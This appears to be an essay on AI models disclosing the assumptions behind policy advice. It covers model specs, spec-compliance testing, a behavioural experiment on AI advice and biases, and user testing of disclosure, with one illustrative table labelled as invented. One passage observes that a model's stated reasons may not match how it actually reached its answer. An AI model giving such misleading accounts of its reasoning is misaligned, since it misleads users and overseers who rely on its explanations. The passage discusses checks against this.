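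Under the February rules, models were supposed to take an objective point of view by default on contested questions and to be willing to present perspectives from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion. This helps with the political side of a dispute about crime, but less with a factual disagreement where one side has better evidence.

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's constitution for Claude emphasises character and virtue, while OpenAI's document sets out rules of action. Telling users what the advice assumes could fit into either, as a specific rule or as part of what honesty requires of an adviser.

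A written rule also doesn't guarantee the behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as quoted in KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements from the developers' own rules. It used each developer's own models as judges and found compliance gaps of up to 20 percent.

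In *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models*, Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha (2026) ask policymakers to check a model's output against original sources and to disclose where and how they used the model, in more detail the more it contributed to the substance. An official could do both and still leave the minister unaware that a recommendation depends on a 10 percent effect, because the official can't check a figure that the model's text leaves out.

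### An experiment on the form of advice

In August 2025, the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT) tested how the form of AI advice changes people's decisions. *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) reports results for 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States, who were randomly assigned to four groups. The first group had no AI. The second could click to consult an assistant built on Google's Gemini Flash 2.5. The third had to send the assistant at least one message before answering, although this group is labelled as having seen advice by default. The fourth had to do the same, but its assistant asked questions to encourage reflection instead of giving answers.

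Each scenario had two versions, and the difference between them should not affect a careful decision, so a smaller gap between participants' choices in the two versions means less bias. In the sunk-cost scenario, participants had booked a hotel room for a meeting and then learned of a better, free room at the library. Some had already paid $300 for the hotel and others only $30, with the rest due on the day. In the outcome-bias scenario, participants had driven a passenger to the airport by the more reliable of two routes and either arrived on time or got stuck. They then chose a route for the next trip.

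The decoy scenario offered a cheap online magazine subscription and an expensive one with print and online access. Half of the participants also saw a print-only subscription at the same price as the combined one, which makes the combined offer look like a bargain. In the anchoring scenario, participants compared the number of babies born in the United States each day with either 100 or 50,000, then estimated the number. In the last scenario, participants judged whether it is acceptable to kill one person to save five, either by diverting a train or by pushing someone in front of it.

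| Gap between the two versions | No AI | Optional | Shown | Reflective |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sunk costs: keeping the hotel (points) | 29 | 23 | 16* | 24 |
| Outcome bias: choosing the worse route (points) | 32 | 26 | 10* | 25 |
| Anchoring: median estimate of daily births | 24,000 | 10,000* | 2,000* | 20,000 |
| Decoy: choosing the cheap subscription (points) | 10 | 18* | 30* | 17 |
| Moral dilemma: approving of the killing (points) | 71 | 66 | 67 | 56* |

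An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the group without AI. Direct answers had the largest effect on all four biases and helped with three of them. In the anchoring task, the assistant could simply give roughly the right figure, about 9,900 births a day. Prompting people to reflect made a significant difference only in the moral dilemma, where participants judged the two killings more alike. They may have been more consistent, but this isn't clearly an improvement, because some moral theories treat pushing a person as worse than diverting a train.

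Direct advice made the decoy effect three times as large. BIT isn't sure why, but in its own trials the assistant correctly pointed out that the print-only option was there to push people towards the combined offer, then recommended the combined offer as the most logical choice. The warning may have been of little use because the recommendation didn't reflect it. Policy advice would have the same flaw if it explained how uncertain therapy's effect is, then recommended funding the programme without taking that uncertainty into account.

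The benefits didn't carry over to new decoy and sunk-cost problems that participants later faced without AI, where the four groups showed no significant differences. So disclosing an assumption once probably isn't enough to make the user watch for it next time.

These results are less secure than their significance levels indicate, because many participants quit. In the group without AI, 94 percent finished, compared with 83 percent with optional advice, 70 percent with advice shown and 65 percent with reflective advice. Those who stayed were younger and had higher incomes on average. BIT calculates that, in the worst case, the dropouts could reverse some of the findings. The experiment is also only indirect evidence about disclosure, because it compared ways of delivering advice and did not test the effect of telling users what the advice assumes.

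### Objections to disclosure

Many users will skip the caveats. Even trained readers have trouble with them, and Vivalt and Coville found that policymakers gave too little weight to confidence intervals. This is a good objection to putting a paragraph of warnings at the end of an answer, but a weaker one to conditional advice, which states the assumption as part of the recommendation. Presentation can also help, as Toma and Bell's calculator did for US officials.

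Numbers can look more precise than the evidence behind them. Participants in BIT's anchoring experiment knew that the first number was random, but it still moved their median estimate by 24,000. A forecast of 12 percent would probably influence an official too, even if the model clearly labelled it as uncertain. But leaving out the number doesn't remove the assumption, since "therapy is good value" also implies an effect of at least 10 percent. The model can round its figures, give a range, and ask for the official's own estimate before showing its figures.

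Conditional advice also lets people choose the assumption that suits them. An official who already wants the programme can say that 15 percent is realistic. Officials can do this without a model's help, however, and a written figure gives colleagues something to challenge and later compare with the result. Not every official will reason backwards from the answer they want. Dewies and colleagues found that officials revised their beliefs about people after seeing real results. The city could also have officials record their estimates before they learn the break-even effect, so that nobody can aim for it.

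Presenting two cases can mislead readers when one has much better evidence. Suppose one case assumes therapy cuts violence by 2 percent and the other assumes 20 percent. A reader who gives them equal weight expects an 11 percent cut and funds the programme. If the evidence favours the lower figure by four to one, the average is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 20 = 5.6 percent, and the city should not fund it. The model has to include how well the evidence supports each case. If only one case is credible, the model should present only that one.

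Finally, the assumption a model states may not be the one behind its advice, because a model's stated reasons are an unreliable guide to how it produced its answer. Conditional advice mostly avoids this problem, because anyone can check the break-even arithmetic without knowing how the model reached its recommendation. If the model states an estimate, a developer can compare it with the effect implied by the model's recommendations. If the two differ widely, the disclosure is misleading. The developer could also have the model make its forecast first and have an ordinary program calculate the recommendation from it. The advice would then depend on the stated figure, although the forecast could still be wrong.

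### Checking that disclosure improves decisions

Developers can already test whether a model follows a written rule. OpenAI, for example, has released evaluations that cover the whole Model Spec. But a model could pass a test on disclosure even if the disclosures didn't change what users decided, so the developer also has to study the users.

One way to test disclosure is to show officials programmes that researchers have already evaluated but the officials are unlikely to know. For each one, the officials read a model's advice with or without disclosure, assigned at random, and decide whether to fund the programme. The developer then compares their decisions with the measured effects. The test needs both good and bad advice, because disclosure should make people reject bad advice without also rejecting good advice.

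In the invented results below, the model's advice is right for 60 decisions out of 100 and wrong for the other 40.

| Version of the answer | Right advice accepted (of 60) | Wrong advice accepted (of 40) | Good decisions (of 100) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No disclosure | 54 | 36 | 58 |
| Conditional advice | 51 | 20 | 71 |
| General warning that AI makes mistakes | 36 | 24 | 52 |

The general warning reduces the number of cases in which people accept wrong advice from 36 to 24, but it makes them reject good advice just as readily, and their decisions get worse overall. A developer who measured only how much wrong advice people accepted would think the warning had worked. The developer should also add up the money gained or lost, since wrongly funding a $2 million programme matters more than wrongly funding a $20,000 one.

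The developer can test whether officials use the stated assumption by changing only the number. Half of the officials read that the expected reduction is 5 percent, and the other half read that it is 15 percent, with break-even at 10 percent in both versions. If both groups fund the programme equally often, they aren't using the figure, even if they can repeat it correctly afterwards.

Longer answers may also drive people away, as the slower versions seem to have done in BIT's experiment. An official who stops reading still has to vote on the budget, so the developer should analyze results for everyone who started, including those who give up on the advice, and record what those people do.
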